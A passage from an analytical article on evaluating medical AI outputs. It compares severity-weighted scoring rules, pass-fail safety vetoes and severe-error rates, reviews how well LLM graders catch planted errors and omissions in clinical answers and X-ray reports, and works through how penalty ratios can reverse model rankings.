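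The ties remained when other automated graders scored part of the HealthBench sample, which suggests that the rubrics were a large part of the problem. Treatment errors and failures to send a patient for urgent care were easier to anticipate than wrong doses or numerical thresholds. Larger penalties would not help with a dose error that no criterion covers.

### Weighted F1 in NOHARM

Wu and colleagues tried to anticipate more of the possible errors in their NOHARM study of AI consultation advice. Eight language models proposed 17,278 good and bad actions, and a physician, with the help of language models, merged similar ones into the list that the experts rated. The resulting score is an F1 with severity weights, which takes five steps:

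1. An automated grader identifies the actions that the advice recommends and matches them to the rubric. A second language model reviews the matches.
2. A full match gets full credit and a partial match gets half, for example if the advice names the right drug but a different dose.
3. Each action gets a severity weight of 1 for mild potential harm, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe, values that the researchers chose to keep rankings stable. Actions that the experts rated uncertain get a weight of one-third.
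4. Weighted precision is the share of the matched recommendations, by weight, that the experts considered appropriate. Weighted recall is the share of all the appropriate actions, by weight, that the advice includes.
5. The score for the case is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model's final score is an average in which every case counts equally.

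NOHARM rates actions, not findings, but its weights can be applied to the two chest X-ray reports from the comparison of formulas. Report A omits only a tension pneumothorax, while Report B omits a moderate pleural effusion and a harmless extra rib. Suppose the pneumothorax has a weight of 24, the effusion 8 and the rib 1, for a total of 33. Neither report adds anything false, so precision is 1 for both.

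| | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain recall | 2/3 = 0.67 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| Plain F1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Weighted recall | 9/33 = 0.27 | 24/33 = 0.73 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.43 | 0.84 |

The weights reverse the ranking and put the safer report well ahead. The harmonic mean also contributes, because it gives Report A a lower score than the 0.64 it would get from an ordinary average of its precision and weighted recall.

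Report B also keeps its lead if it puts the pneumothorax on the wrong side, a mistake that dropped it below Report A in CRIMSON. With half credit, its recall falls to 12/33 and its F1 to about 0.53, assuming precision stays at 1. But half credit is generous when the wrong detail is itself dangerous. Advice that names the right drug at ten times the dose could still earn half credit, unless the rubric lists the overdose as a separate inappropriate action.

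Correct items can still make up for a dangerous error, but it takes three moderate items or 24 mild ones to offset each severe one. Suppose a doctor should take one severe and ten moderate actions in a case. Advice that includes all ten moderate actions but omits the severe one has a recall of 80/104 and an F1 of 0.87. Advice that includes the severe action but only six of the moderate ones has a recall of 72/104 and an F1 of 0.82. The more dangerous advice scores higher because it includes four more moderate actions.

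Averaging over cases has the same weakness here as in CRIMSON, because missing a patient's only finding gives a recall of 0, however minor or serious that finding is.

### When one dangerous error fails the case

Med Evidence Bench, a set of 1,536 Chinese-language test items, has a rule that prevents this trade within a case. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, award no points for an item if the answer contains any safety-critical error:

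score = points earned on items without a safety-critical error / all points available

In 365 of the items, the AI model gets a complete laboratory report with little other information and has to work out what is wrong with the patient. This is closer to diagnostic reporting than most medical benchmarks are, although the model interprets test results rather than describing an image. If the same rule applied to the insulin question, and inventing a blood sugar reading counted as safety-critical, the first answer would fall from 0.64 to 0. The plainer answer would still score 0.50 and would rank first.

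A rule this strict needs an accurate grader, because one wrongly reported error removes all the points for an item. The laboratory items have 715 criteria for critical errors, or about two each. If the grader wrongly reported an error on 2% of those checks, and its mistakes were independent, about 4% of faultless answers would score zero.

Zhao and colleagues also publish a separate safety score for the laboratory items, equal to 1 minus the share of the available penalty points that a model incurred. The ten models ranged from 0.926 to 0.982 on this score, compared with 0.182 to 0.447 on the main score for the same items. The safety score is worth publishing because the main score can't show whether a model lost points through dangerous errors or incomplete answers. But the safety scores are close together, so small differences between models should carry little weight.

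Other rubrics record a fail separately from the points. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Action Gap by Evaluating LLMs in Dynamic Dental Clinical Scenarios* (2026), a model passes a safety check only if it meets the pass criteria and triggers no fail criteria. A failure acts as a "clinical veto", however well the model scores on effectiveness. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) has graders rate harm avoidance from 1 to 5 and separately flag any safety-critical error. They use a list of requirements for each case, written before anyone sees the answers, which makes it harder to change the standard to favor a particular model.

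*ResidencyRL* (2026), which trains AI models in simulated clinics, takes a middle course by subtracting fixed amounts for serious errors. A model loses 3 points for a contraindicated action (one that the patient's condition rules out) and 2 for inventing clinical information. It keeps the points it earned elsewhere, which can still outweigh the error.

An imaging example avoids the trade in a different way, by giving no credit for correct findings. To create worked examples for an automated grader, *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) converts radiologists' error counts into scores:

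score = max(0, 1 − 0.15 × number of significant errors)

Correct findings cannot offset an error under this formula. But the formula treats all significant errors alike, so Reports A and B would tie at 0.85, assuming the missed rib is insignificant. The score also reaches zero at the seventh significant error, so further errors don't lower it.

### Counting cases with a severe error

Evaluators can also drop points and report the percentage of cases in which a model makes at least one severe error. Wu and colleagues report this rate alongside their weighted F1, and it ranges from 2.9% to 24.6% across models. The percentage is easier to understand than an F1 of 0.84, and good advice in other cases cannot offset a severe error.

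However, it can make recommending nothing look safer than it is. The imaginary adviser who never recommends anything would pass 63% of NOHARM's cases. The weighted F1 would reveal this failure, because the adviser's recall would be zero in every case with an appropriate action.

The radiologists who reviewed reports by the AI model MAIRA-X used a similar measure, in which a single critical error gave a report the lowest grade. A later analysis in *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* covers the 561 X-ray studies with complete ratings and gives stronger evidence that critical errors were more common in the AI reports than in the human ones. The difference was 1.6 percentage points (95% interval 0.4 to 2.9). Since the human rate was 3.0%, the AI rate could be anywhere from slightly higher to nearly double.

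That study counted an error as "critical" if it might affect care or require a call to the referring doctor, so the rate covers more than dangerous errors. A narrower definition would have measured danger more closely but left fewer events to compare.

Small numbers make all of these rates imprecise, so two equally safe models could easily look very different. If a model's true rate of severe errors is 5%, a test on 100 independent cases will turn up two or fewer about one time in eight, and eight or more about equally often.

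Adding variants of the same cases helps less than it seems to. NOHARM has 1,100 items, but they consist of 100 cases and ten reworded versions of each. Wu and colleagues report that results within a case have a correlation of 0.5 to 0.85. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent cases:

1,100 / (1 + 10 × correlation) = about 116 to 183

If that correlation also holds for severe errors, the lowest rate, 2.9%, rests on the equivalent of only three to five of them.

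### What each rule lets a model trade

Suppose two models each write reports for 100 patients who all have the three findings from the example above. Model P writes 95 perfect reports but misses the tension pneumothorax in the other five, like Report A. Model Q never misses a pneumothorax, but all 100 of its reports omit the effusion and the rib, like Report B.

| Score | Model P | Model Q | Better model |
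|---|---|---|---|
| Average weighted F1 | 0.97 | 0.84 | P |
| The same average, with zero for any report containing a dangerous error | 0.95 | 0.84 | P |
| Reports with a dangerous error | 5% | 0% | Q |
| Reports with a management-changing error | 5% | 100% | P |

Giving the dangerous reports a zero lowers Model P's average by only 0.02. The rule stops the other findings in a report from making up for the missed pneumothorax, but the 95 perfect reports can still offset it in the average. Med Evidence Bench has the same limitation because it adds up the points from all its items. Only the rate of dangerous errors keeps good reports on some patients from offsetting dangerous reports on others.

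That rate favors Model Q, although few hospitals would want a model that misses a moderate effusion in every patient. Widening the cutoff to count all management-changing errors puts Model P ahead again, but it also gives a missed effusion the same weight as a missed pneumothorax.

Letting good parts of a single patient's report or advice offset a dangerous error is hard to defend. Good advice about fluids doesn't make up for failing to call for help when the hemophilia patient is bleeding to death. Trade-offs between patients are different, because anyone choosing between Models P and Q has to weigh five missed emergencies against 100 missed effusions. Using a severe-error rate still involves that judgment, because it gives errors below the severity threshold no weight, so no number of them can equal one error above it.

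A reasonable compromise is to set a maximum rate of dangerous errors and use a weighted score to rank only the models that stay below it. The maximum has to be high enough for a test of that size to check. A model that makes no dangerous errors in 100 independent cases could still have a true rate of about 3%, and showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 cases with no dangerous errors.

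## Whether automated graders see the dangerous errors

A maximum rate of dangerous errors, like any penalty, works only if the grader finds the errors. In large comparisons of AI systems, the grader is usually a language model. If it doesn't notice that a draft missed a tension pneumothorax, the draft loses no points, however large the penalty.

### Where an error can get lost

A grader that compares a draft with a reference report has to list the findings in both, match them, identify any that are missing or added, and weight each error by its importance. Suppose the reference report describes a large left tension pneumothorax and a moderate right pleural effusion, and the draft mentions only the effusion. CRIMSON gives the pneumothorax a weight of 1 and the effusion 0.5, so the draft should score 0.5/1.5, or 0.33.

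If the grader misses the pneumothorax in the reference report, only the effusion counts, and the draft gets a perfect score of 0.5/0.5. A draft can also get undeserved credit if the grader matches findings incorrectly. "Collapsed lung" can mean a pneumothorax or atelectasis, in which part of the lung loses its air, often with minor consequences. If the grader confused the two, a draft that mentioned only atelectasis would get credit for reporting an emergency. In this example, a wrong severity label inflates the score less than a missed finding does. If the grader rates the pneumothorax as actionable but not urgent, the first draft's score rises only to 0.5/1, or 0.50.

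CRIMSON gives no credit for an unmatched finding, so it doesn't rely on the grader to detect omissions. GREEN's grader has to count missing findings directly, so it has one more chance to miss one.

### Errors planted in medical answers

Farrow and colleagues, who planted single errors in answers to medical questions, also broke down their HealthBench results by kind of error. OpenAI's o3 wrote the original answers. Two language models selected which of 13 kinds of error each answer could plausibly contain, and a third edited the answer to introduce one of them. A program checked that the edit stayed within set limits, and another model checked that the error was present and could affect diagnosis or management.

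This produced 1,921 pairs of answers to 458 questions. GPT-4.1, HealthBench's usual grader, scored the two answers in each pair separately. The intact answer scored higher in 31% of pairs and the flawed one in 11%. The two tied in the other 58%.

The researchers then wrote a new criterion worth −7 points for each kind of error, based on the definitions in their list of error types. The table compares the original rubrics with the new criteria.

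| Planted error | Pairs | Original rubric: intact answer higher | Original rubric: flawed answer higher | New criterion: flawed answer flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage (advising a patient to wait who needs urgent care) | 55 | 72.8% | 3.7% | 43.6% |
| Wrong treatment | 233 | 60.5% | 5.6% | 61.8% |
| Missed contraindication | 44 | 56.7% | 4.6% | 56.8% |
| Over-triage (urging emergency care for a minor problem) | 103 | 46.6% | 11.6% | 86.4% |
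| Omission | 226 | 33.6% | 10.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 118 | 31.3% | 12.7% | 27.1% |
| Wrong dose | 146 | 19.9% | 11.6% | 30.8% |
| Unsupported extra diagnosis | 42 | 19.0% | 14.2% | 59.5% |
| Fabricated evidence | 436 | 18.8% | 15.6% | 90.6% |
| Wrong numerical threshold | 228 | 15.8% | 12.3% | 16.7% |

*Ten of the 13 kinds of error, from Farrow and colleagues. Each new criterion in the table flagged fewer than 2% of the intact answers.*

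The new under-triage criterion flagged 24 of the 55 flawed answers and none of the 55 intact ones, so it clearly responds to the error. However, the original rubrics already favored the intact answer in 73% of the same pairs. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the original rubrics only had to rank two answers, while the new criterion had to flag one by itself. Still, a physician writing a rubric for an urgent case can name the care the patient needs, and a general warning about delay may not replace that.

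The omission criterion originally described an answer that "does not include a critical step." GPT-4.1 marked it as met even when it had just written that nothing was missing, perhaps because it confused meeting the criterion with including the step. The researchers changed the wording to "fails to include a critical management step, instruction or safeguard." The reworded criterion flagged none of the intact answers, but it caught only 5 of the 226 omissions.

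The high figure for fabricated evidence is misleading too. The researchers replaced the invented studies in 30 flawed answers with real ones published after 2024, and the grader still flagged 29 of the 30 as fabricated. With real studies from before 2024, it flagged 8 of 10. The grader was probably flagging unfamiliar citations, whether or not the studies were real.

### A gap in the rubric or a gap in the grader

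A tied score can mean that no criterion covered the error, or that a criterion covered it and the grader applied it badly. To distinguish these cases, Farrow and colleagues had three language models check whether any of the question's criteria concerned the altered content. None did for 66% of the planted errors. The share was 88% for wrong thresholds and 72% for wrong doses, but only 24% for under-triage.

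This explanation fits omissions less well. About two-thirds of omissions had at least one relevant criterion, but on those criteria the intact answer beat the flawed one only about 18 percentage points more often than it lost, compared with about 46 points for under-triage. The remaining text may still have satisfied some of the criteria, but the grader probably overlooked many omissions that the rubric covered.

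A newer grader helped with some errors and not others. In a second set of 2,039 pairs, replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the score for under-triage from 0.69 to 0.85 but lowered the score for omissions from 0.63 to 0.60. A score of 0.5 is chance, and ties count as half a win.

Running the grader again doesn't help much either. When the researchers regraded the original pairs on another day, 87% got the same result, and the overall score rose only from 0.594 to 0.598.

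### Noticing what is absent

Fox and colleagues tested omissions directly, using notes of medical consultations. AI scribes draft such notes from a recording, and a second model often checks the draft against the transcript. The researchers built pairs of notes that differed by one fact. In 293 pairs they removed a fact, such as a drug allergy or an examination result, and in 202 they added or altered one.

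They tried eight versions of the grader, which differed in whether the instructions mentioned completeness, whether the grader gave a yes-or-no verdict or a score, and whether it graded each note once or eight times. On added or altered facts, the graders put the two notes in the right order 79% to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. On omissions, they did so 50% to 63% of the time, where 50% is chance. On omissions of critical facts, the best version did only slightly better, at 68%.

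Those figures come from pairs, but in practice a grader gets one note, with no intact copy for comparison. The best version that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two of the yes-or-no versions flagged more than 40% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the complete notes.

Better instructions made little difference. Composo, the lead author's company, uses a grader whose prompt included the line "omissions are NOT errors." Deleting that line changed its result on omission pairs from 0.518 to 0.505, and telling it to report omissions raised the result only to 0.556. The result is more believable because the company's own product did badly. The team also used software that rewrites prompts and keeps the better ones, but none of the gains carried over to new consultations.

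The graders improved when the researchers had a model list the facts in the transcript before it saw the note, then check whether the note included each one. This replaced the open question "Is anything missing?", which gives a model no text to examine, with questions that have definite answers, such as "Does the note mention the clindamycin allergy?"

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
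|---|---|---|
| Best single-prompt version that gave scores | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate steps: list the facts, then check each one | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt with the same two steps | 36.9% | 6.2% |

*Results from Fox and colleagues.*

Both methods still missed most of the omissions. The figures may also slightly overstate how well the methods work, because the researchers chose the rules for flagging a note after seeing results. The single prompt performed close to chance unless the model had room to reason before answering, which the eight original versions didn't allow.

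The list also has to be selective. A cruder version that checked about 62 facts per consultation flagged 98.7% of the complete notes, because doctors don't write everything down. CRIMSON avoids some of this problem by ignoring normal findings.

Physicians may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians who reviewed the messages caught omissions about as often as factual errors, but they caught only about a quarter to a third of each.

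Diagnostic reports should be easier to check for omissions than consultation notes, because a reference report is much shorter than a transcript and is already close to a list of findings. But language models have trouble finding omissions even when given both texts. Fox and colleagues describe AbsenceBench, a 2025 test by Fu and colleagues that gave models an original document and an edited copy. The models found inserted text with F1 scores of 86% to 99.5%, depending on the type of document, but their scores averaged 57% lower for deleted text.

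The gap seems smaller on X-ray reports. When Schwartz and colleagues compared metrics, CRIMSON was only somewhat better at ranking reports by false findings than by missed findings.

### Harmless rewording flagged as an error

Graders can also mistake harmless changes for significant errors. Lu and colleagues gave eight language models the 400 pairs of chest X-ray reports in ReEvalMed, half with a significant error and half with only a harmless change. When the models did the whole task in one step, seven of the eight flagged between 91.5% and 100% of the significant errors but accepted only 8% to 84% of the harmless changes.

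| Grader | Significant errors flagged | Harmless changes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5% | 84.0% |
| LingShu-32B (medical model) | 99.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.5% | 42.5% |
| Hulu-Med-32B (medical model) | 100% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.5% | 8.0% |
| FineRadScore | 86.5% | 68.5% |
| CRIMSON, small version | 75.0% | 80.5% |
| GREEN | 53.5% | 41.5% |
| MedGemma-4B after training by Lu and colleagues | 75.5% | 80.0% |

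*Selected results from Lu and colleagues.*

These graders had a short reference report to compare with, and they got credit for flagging a report whatever their reason. That may explain why their detection rates are high despite the results on omissions, which make up 40 of the 200 significant errors. Hulu-Med-32B flagged every report with a significant error, but it accepted fewer than a quarter of the harmless ones, so its perfect detection rate is weak evidence that it can recognize significant errors.

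A grader that flags harmless rewordings as errors can rank the wrong model first. Suppose one AI system makes a significant error in 10 of 100 reports and words the rest exactly like the reference. A second system makes a significant error in 5 reports and harmlessly rewords the other 95. A grader that catches every significant error but accepts only 64% of rewordings would flag 10 of the first system's reports and about 39 of the second's. Ranking by flags would put the first system ahead, even though it makes twice as many significant errors.

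Splitting the work into two steps, first finding the differences and then judging each one, had no consistent effect. The share of harmless changes that GPT-5.1 accepted rose from 42.5% to 69.5%, and its detection rate fell only slightly. The share accepted fell from 84% to 51% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 64% to 5.5% for LingShu-32B.

Lu and colleagues also trained small models to label the severity of errors. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write two altered versions of each of 2,000 chest X-ray reports, one with a significant error and one with a harmless change. A clinician checked 400 of the 4,000 pairs of original and altered reports and approved 93%. The models were first trained to produce the right kind of output, then to prefer the correct severity label to its opposite.

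Training raised the share of significant errors that MedGemma-4B flagged from 49% to 75.5%, and the share of harmless changes it accepted from 9% to 80%. The model is small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, so patient reports needn't be sent elsewhere. But LingShu-32B has a higher average of the two rates without any of this training (81.8% against 77.8%), and Claude Sonnet 4.5's average is higher still.

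The balanced grader is also the wrong choice for finding dangerous errors, because it misses about a quarter of the significant ones. A radiologist can dismiss a false alarm, but nobody reviews an error that the grader didn't flag. LingShu-32B would be more useful as a first filter, with a person checking what it flags.

The gain from training may be smaller on other reports. Claude wrote the training pairs using patterns it drew from ReEvalMed's cases, so the training errors resembled those in the test. The researchers also tested the graders on 50 reports from a different collection. The trained MedGemma-4B, FineRadScore and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all got every report right, which suggests that this second test was too easy to tell the graders apart.

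### Whether scores fall as errors get worse

Flagging an error as significant is only part of grading severity. A metric should also give lower scores to worse errors, and *ReEvalMed* tests this with five versions of each reference report, from harmless to severe:

- **Group 0:** changes of style only.
- **Group 1:** small factual changes that don't matter clinically.
- **Group 2:** one significant error, such as naming the wrong lobes of the lungs.
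- **Group 3:** several significant errors, usually three.
- **Group 4:** a contradiction, such as reporting that a catheter is out and later that it is in the wrong position.

Scores fell from group 0 to group 1 and from group 2 to group 3. But for every metric tested, they rose from group 1 to group 2, where the first significant error appears, and from group 3 to group 4.

The researchers attribute both rises to how much text changed. The harmless edits in group 1 often reworded long passages, while the significant error in group 2 might change only a few words, so metrics that respond to overall similarity rated the dangerous report higher. Similarly, a contradiction adds only one sentence, whereas three errors alter much more of the report.

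The test used only four reference reports, so each group's average comes from four pairs, and one unusual report could move it. GREEN was also the only metric in the test that uses a large language model as its grader, so the result is weak evidence about CRIMSON or newer graders.

The rise from group 1 to group 2 is more worrying. It is less clear that group 4 deserves the lowest scores, because one report in group 3 invents a consolidation, a pleural effusion and a pneumothorax, which could lead to unnecessary treatment. A contradiction about a catheter damages trust in the report, but the reader has a good chance of noticing it and checking the image.

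### Why some graders agree well with clinicians

Other studies report much better results. In NOHARM, the study of AI consultation advice, Wu and colleagues found that their automated grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another (kappa of 0.804 versus 0.784).

The NOHARM grader, however, had an easier task, because it only had to decide whether the advice included each action on the physicians' list. The same kind of question helped in the experiments on consultation notes, but here clinicians had reviewed the list. An omission is an action on the list that the grader doesn't find in the advice.

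A prepared list can't help with a dangerous action that isn't on it. The kappa is also calculated across all the actions, so it doesn't show how often the grader missed omissions that could cause severe harm. If only a small share of the listed actions could cause severe harm when omitted, the grader could do badly on them and still have a high kappa.

CRIMSON's severity labels also agree fairly well with clinicians' labels. Baharoon and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's labels with those of three radiologists and found agreement of 81.6%, 80.5% and 75.4%. A smaller model they trained to imitate GPT-5.2 reached 80.3%, 76.7% and 73.5%. Most disagreements were between neighboring levels. These are less serious than confusing an emergency with an age-related change, but moving an error from "urgent" to "actionable, non-urgent" still halves its weight.

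These percentages cover only errors that both the grader and the radiologist found. An error that the grader missed has no severity label from the grader to compare, so it can't lower the agreement. Suppose a grader finds 60% of the dangerous errors and gives the right severity to 80% of those. Its agreement on dangerous errors would be 80%, but only 48% of all dangerous errors would get the right penalty.

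The good and bad results are compatible because graders can match a draft to a prepared list and label the errors they have found, yet still be poor at finding errors without a list, especially omissions. A metric that uses a reference report falls between these two cases, because the report contains the items for the list but the grader has to extract them.

### How missed omissions flatter a model

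A grader that misses one kind of error more often than another favors models that make mostly that kind. If it missed every kind equally often, all models would look safer than they are, but their order would usually stay the same. Suppose two models each make 20 dangerous errors in 1,000 reports. Model R mostly omits findings, and Model S mostly invents them. If the grader catches half of the omissions and 90% of the false findings, Model R will look safer than Model S.

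| | Model R | Model S |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous omissions | 16 | 4 |
| Dangerous false findings | 4 | 16 |
| **Actual total** | **20** | **20** |
| Omissions caught | 8 | 2 |
| False findings caught | 3.6 | 14.4 |
| **Total the grader counts** | **11.6** | **16.4** |

Model R appears to make about 30% fewer dangerous errors than Model S, although the two models are equally dangerous. If Model R made 28 such errors in the same proportions, 40% more than Model S, its count would be 16.2 and it would still look slightly safer.

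A larger penalty widens Model R's false lead, from about 14 points at 3 points per dangerous error to about 115 at 24 points per error. The penalty applies only to errors the grader catches, so raising it can't make up for the ones the grader misses.

Evaluators can correct the counts if they know how often the grader catches each kind of error. They can estimate this by planting errors in reports and counting how many the grader finds. In the example, dividing Model R's counts by the catch rates gives 8/0.5 + 3.6/0.9 = 20, the correct total.

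The correction depends on accurate estimates of the grader's catch rates. If the grader finds 10 of 20 planted omissions, the true rate could plausibly be from 30% to 70%, and Model R's 8 detected omissions could represent 11 to 27 real ones. With 200 planted omissions at the same catch rate, the range narrows to about 14 to 19. The planted omissions should also include the rare emergencies that carry the largest penalties, because a grader may not catch a missing pneumothorax as often as a missing effusion.

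## How large the penalty should be and when it reverses an order

Even if a grader catches every dangerous error, someone must still decide how many points to deduct for each one. The *penalty ratio* is the number of minor errors that one dangerous error counts for, and it varies between published schemes. CRIMSON's highest weight is 4 times its lowest non-zero weight. In NOHARM, which scores consultation advice, the highest is 24 times the lowest. If two models make different mixes of errors, the ratio can determine which one ranks first.

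### Where the weights come from

CRIMSON's weights halve from each level to the next, but Baharoon and colleagues neither derive them nor test others. Their advice from radiologists supports the order of the levels but doesn't establish that missing a tension pneumothorax is exactly as bad as missing two moderate effusions. FineRadScore also counts its most severe errors four times as much as its least severe, but only because its points are the level numbers, 1 to 4.

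Wu and colleagues used a grid search to choose the harm weights for NOHARM. They ranked the models under many combinations of weights for mild, moderate and severe harm, and compared each ranking with those from combinations one step away on the grid. They then took the lowest weights at which these neighboring rankings agreed with a Kendall's tau of 0.95, which were 1 for mild, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe harm. For the 24 systems in their main analysis, a tau of 0.95 means that about 7 of the 276 pairs of systems change order.

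The search makes the ranking robust to small changes in the weights, which is useful when nobody knows the right ones. It doesn't show that one severe harm is as bad as 24 mild ones, because the physicians rated each action separately and never compared a group of mild harms with a severe one. A ranking can also be stable for reasons unrelated to harm. Once severe errors dominate the score, raising their weight further hardly changes the order, so any sufficiently high weights will pass. Choosing the lowest weights that pass is a sensible safeguard, but those weights still depend on which models are in the test.

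CRIMSON and NOHARM differ less at the top of their scales than their overall ratios suggest. An urgent finding in CRIMSON counts as much as two actionable ones, and a severe harm in NOHARM counts as much as three moderate ones. Most of the difference is between the middle and lowest weighted levels, where CRIMSON's ratio is 2 and NOHARM's is 8. This is slightly odd, because CRIMSON's lowest weighted level covers findings with minimal clinical impact, while NOHARM's covers mild harm to the patient. By those definitions, CRIMSON should have the wider spread.

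Machine translation researchers had earlier chosen weights in a similar way. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark translation errors as major or minor. They fixed the weight of a minor error at 1 and tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major one, resampling the data to see how stable the ranking of systems was. They chose 5, half the value recommended in the field's standard, because it best balanced a stable ranking with the ability to tell systems apart. The ability to tell systems apart matters for medical scores too, because a heavy weight on rare errors adds a lot of noise.

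Freitag and colleagues also dropped the standard's "critical" level, because its definition often depends on context and they expected raters to apply it subjectively. A medical score can't drop that level, since critical errors matter most. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) kept it and compared four sets of weights. Rankings from resampled data had a correlation of 0.27 when the weights were 1, 5 and 10, but only about 0.05 when critical errors counted 15 or 25. Even 0.27 is low, so the test only weakly supports any of the four sets.

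### How many false alarms a miss is worth

Decision theory starts from the harms instead of the ranking. Suppose a patient would accept a biopsy if the chance of cancer were at least 10%, but not if it were lower. At exactly 10%, having the biopsy and going without it are equally good choices. Among 100 such patients, going without would miss 10 cancers, and having the biopsy would put 90 people through it unnecessarily. If those outcomes are equally bad, one missed cancer is as bad as nine unnecessary biopsies. For any threshold probability *p*:

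harm of a miss / harm of a false alarm = (1 − *p*) / *p*

Vickers and Elkin turned this relationship into a way of comparing diagnostic models in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). For *N* patients, they calculate a *net benefit*, which counts the cases found and subtracts the false alarms at the exchange rate that the threshold implies:

net benefit = true positives/*N* − (false positives/*N*) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

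*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) gives an example of 100 men who have a raised result on a blood test for prostate cancer. Doing a biopsy on all 100 would find high-grade cancer in 25 of them. Doing a biopsy only on the 72 who also test positive for a new marker would find 22 of those cancers and avoid 25 unnecessary biopsies.

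| Unnecessary biopsies that equal one missed cancer | Threshold | Net benefit, biopsy everyone | Net benefit, use the marker | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 6.3% | 9.5% | Use the marker |
| 9 | 10% | 16.7% | 16.4% | Biopsy everyone |
| 19 | 5% | 21.1% | 19.4% | Biopsy everyone |

The marker misses 3 cancers and avoids 25 unnecessary biopsies, so the plans tie when one missed cancer counts as much as 25/3, or about 8.3, unnecessary biopsies. For anyone who gives a missed cancer less weight than that, the marker is the better plan.

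The exchange rate is a matter of judgment, but doctors already make such judgments. The 2016 paper describes a hypothetical urologist who would do at most 10 biopsies to find one high-grade cancer. The urologist thinks that nobody should have a biopsy at a risk below 5%, partly because the biopsy itself causes an infection about 4% of the time, and that few patients would refuse one at a risk above 20%. Those two limits correspond to exchange rates of 19 and 4, so the reasonable rates differ almost fivefold even for a single, well-understood decision.

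*A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* uses a similar range for an AI model that classifies breast cell samples. Its thresholds for sending a sample to an expert run from 5% to 30%, so a missed cancer counts as much as 19 unnecessary referrals at the lowest threshold and about 2.3 at the highest. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) suggest labeling the threshold axis of a decision curve "preference" and recommending a model only if it gives the most benefit across a whole range of preferences.

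The same reasoning can set penalties for a diagnostic report. If a hospital would repeat up to 20 chest X-rays to find one missed pneumothorax, a miss is as bad as 19 false alarms. For minor errors, the hospital could ask its radiologists how many small corrections they would accept to avoid one missed pneumothorax. They might say hundreds if each correction takes a few seconds, and penalties of 4 and 24 would then both be far too low. The number could be much smaller if the minor errors reach the patient's record uncorrected.

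Net benefit doesn't fit reports perfectly because it was designed for one decision with two possible mistakes, and a report may contain a dozen findings with different consequences. A false pneumothorax may lead to a second X-ray and a false mass to a biopsy, so one ratio can't cover both. But unlike expert advice on levels or a grid search, the method makes clear whose harms a ratio represents and which decision it assumes.

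The ratio should also depend on where a hospital uses the system. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned score with six parts, one of which, "Care", measures the effect of errors on patient safety. Users could change the weights of the parts, giving more to safety and completeness in emergency triage, and more to accuracy and detail in cancer follow-up. This is reasonable, but it is so far only a proposal from the developer of one of the systems to be scored. A developer could also choose weights that favor its own model, unless somebody fixes them before seeing the results.

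### The break-even ratio

When people disagree about the penalty ratio, it helps to know which ratios would change the result. Suppose a score adds up penalty points, with 1 for a minor error and *k* for a dangerous one. Model A makes *m*A minor and *s*A dangerous errors, and Model B makes *m*B and *s*B. They tie when their totals are equal:

*m*A + *k* × *s*A = *m*B + *k* × *s*B

Solving for *k* gives the break-even ratio:

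*k* = (*m*A − *m*B) / (*s*B − *s*A)

The numerator is the number of extra minor errors A makes, and the denominator is the number of dangerous errors it avoids. Suppose that in 100 reports, A makes 60 minor errors and 2 dangerous ones, while B makes 40 minor errors and 4 dangerous ones. Then *k* = 20/2 = 10, so choosing A means accepting 10 extra minor errors for each dangerous error avoided.

At CRIMSON's ratio of 4 to 1, A has 68 penalty points and B has 56, so B ranks first. At NOHARM's ratio of 24 to 1, A has 108 and B has 136, so A ranks first. To choose between them, a hospital only has to decide whether one dangerous error is worse than 10 minor errors.

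The example also shows why a stable ranking isn't enough for choosing the ratio. B stays first when *k* changes from 4 to 5, and A stays first when *k* changes from 24 to 25, so the ranking is stable in both ranges even though the order is reversed.

Sometimes no penalty can reverse the order. If Model C makes 50 minor errors and 1 dangerous one, it makes fewer errors of both kinds than A, so it ranks above A at every positive ratio. The formula gives a break-even ratio of −10, which has no meaning as a penalty. If two models make the same number of dangerous errors, there is no break-even ratio, and the one with fewer minor errors always ranks first.

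A model's lead can be safe from reversal even if it makes more minor errors than its rival. If A had made 41 minor errors instead of 60, it would still have one more than B, but the break-even ratio would be 1/2. Nobody proposes to count a dangerous error as less than a minor one, so A would rank first under any sensible penalty. In general, a model with fewer dangerous errors and fewer errors in total can't lose its lead when the penalty rises.

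This test extends to more levels. Start with the dangerous errors, then add the next level, and so on, keeping a running total for each model:

| Errors | Model D | Model E | D, running total | E, running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Other management-changing | 12 | 11 | 15 | 15 |
| Minor | 40 | 45 | 55 | 60 |

Model D makes more management-changing errors below the dangerous level than Model E, but its running total of errors, counted from the most severe level down, is never higher than E's. D therefore has the lower penalty under any weights that rise with severity, so people who disagree about the weights can still agree on the ranking. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, the penalties are 76 for D and 83 for E, and with weights of 24, 8 and 1, they are 208 and 229.

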